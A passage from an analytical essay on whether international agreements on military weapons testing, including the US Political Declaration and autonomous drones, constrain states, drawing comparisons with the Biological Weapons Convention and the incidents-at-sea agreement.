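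Military hotlines also work only if both sides answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, and China declined. China has more than once cut off military contacts to show displeasure, usually when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

### Do such texts bind only the scrupulous?

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention, another 1972 agreement without inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Yet the Soviet navy mostly kept the agreement on incidents at sea, where breaches were visible at once and a collision could sink either ship. A germ factory could stay hidden, and Soviet leaders thought it might give them an advantage.

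As with the germ factory, outsiders can rarely see when an army cuts tests. But as with the collision, the army may be harmed by its own decision, because the weapons may fail in its hands. Each side therefore has a reason to test even without an agreement. That reason is weakest for a cheap attack drone that will stay in its crate until the fighting starts, and signing an agreement is unlikely to compensate for the weaker incentive.

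The American record since 2023 supports the sceptics, though not quite in the way they intend, because the Political Declaration did not restrain even the country that wrote it. The United States loosened its own testing rules in 2025 and 2026. Each state decides what testing is "appropriate", so Hegseth could halve the staff of DOT&E without clearly breaking the declaration. That same discretion means the declaration can't have put the United States at much of a disadvantage, and nobody seems to have identified an American weapon that arrived late because of any of these texts.

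A country has much more reason to fear being the only one to comply when the rules are strict. A treaty that required 300 flights in every climate before fielding would delay an army that obeyed it by months, and a rival could secretly ignore it. A looser agreement avoids that delay and can still do some good if each side would rather test as long as it expects the other to. Chinese officials who read American test standards, and then see American auditors complain publicly when the Pentagon neglects them, have some reason to believe the standards are real. Beijing could give Americans similar grounds for trust by publishing reports on rejected weapons, even years late and with sensitive details removed.
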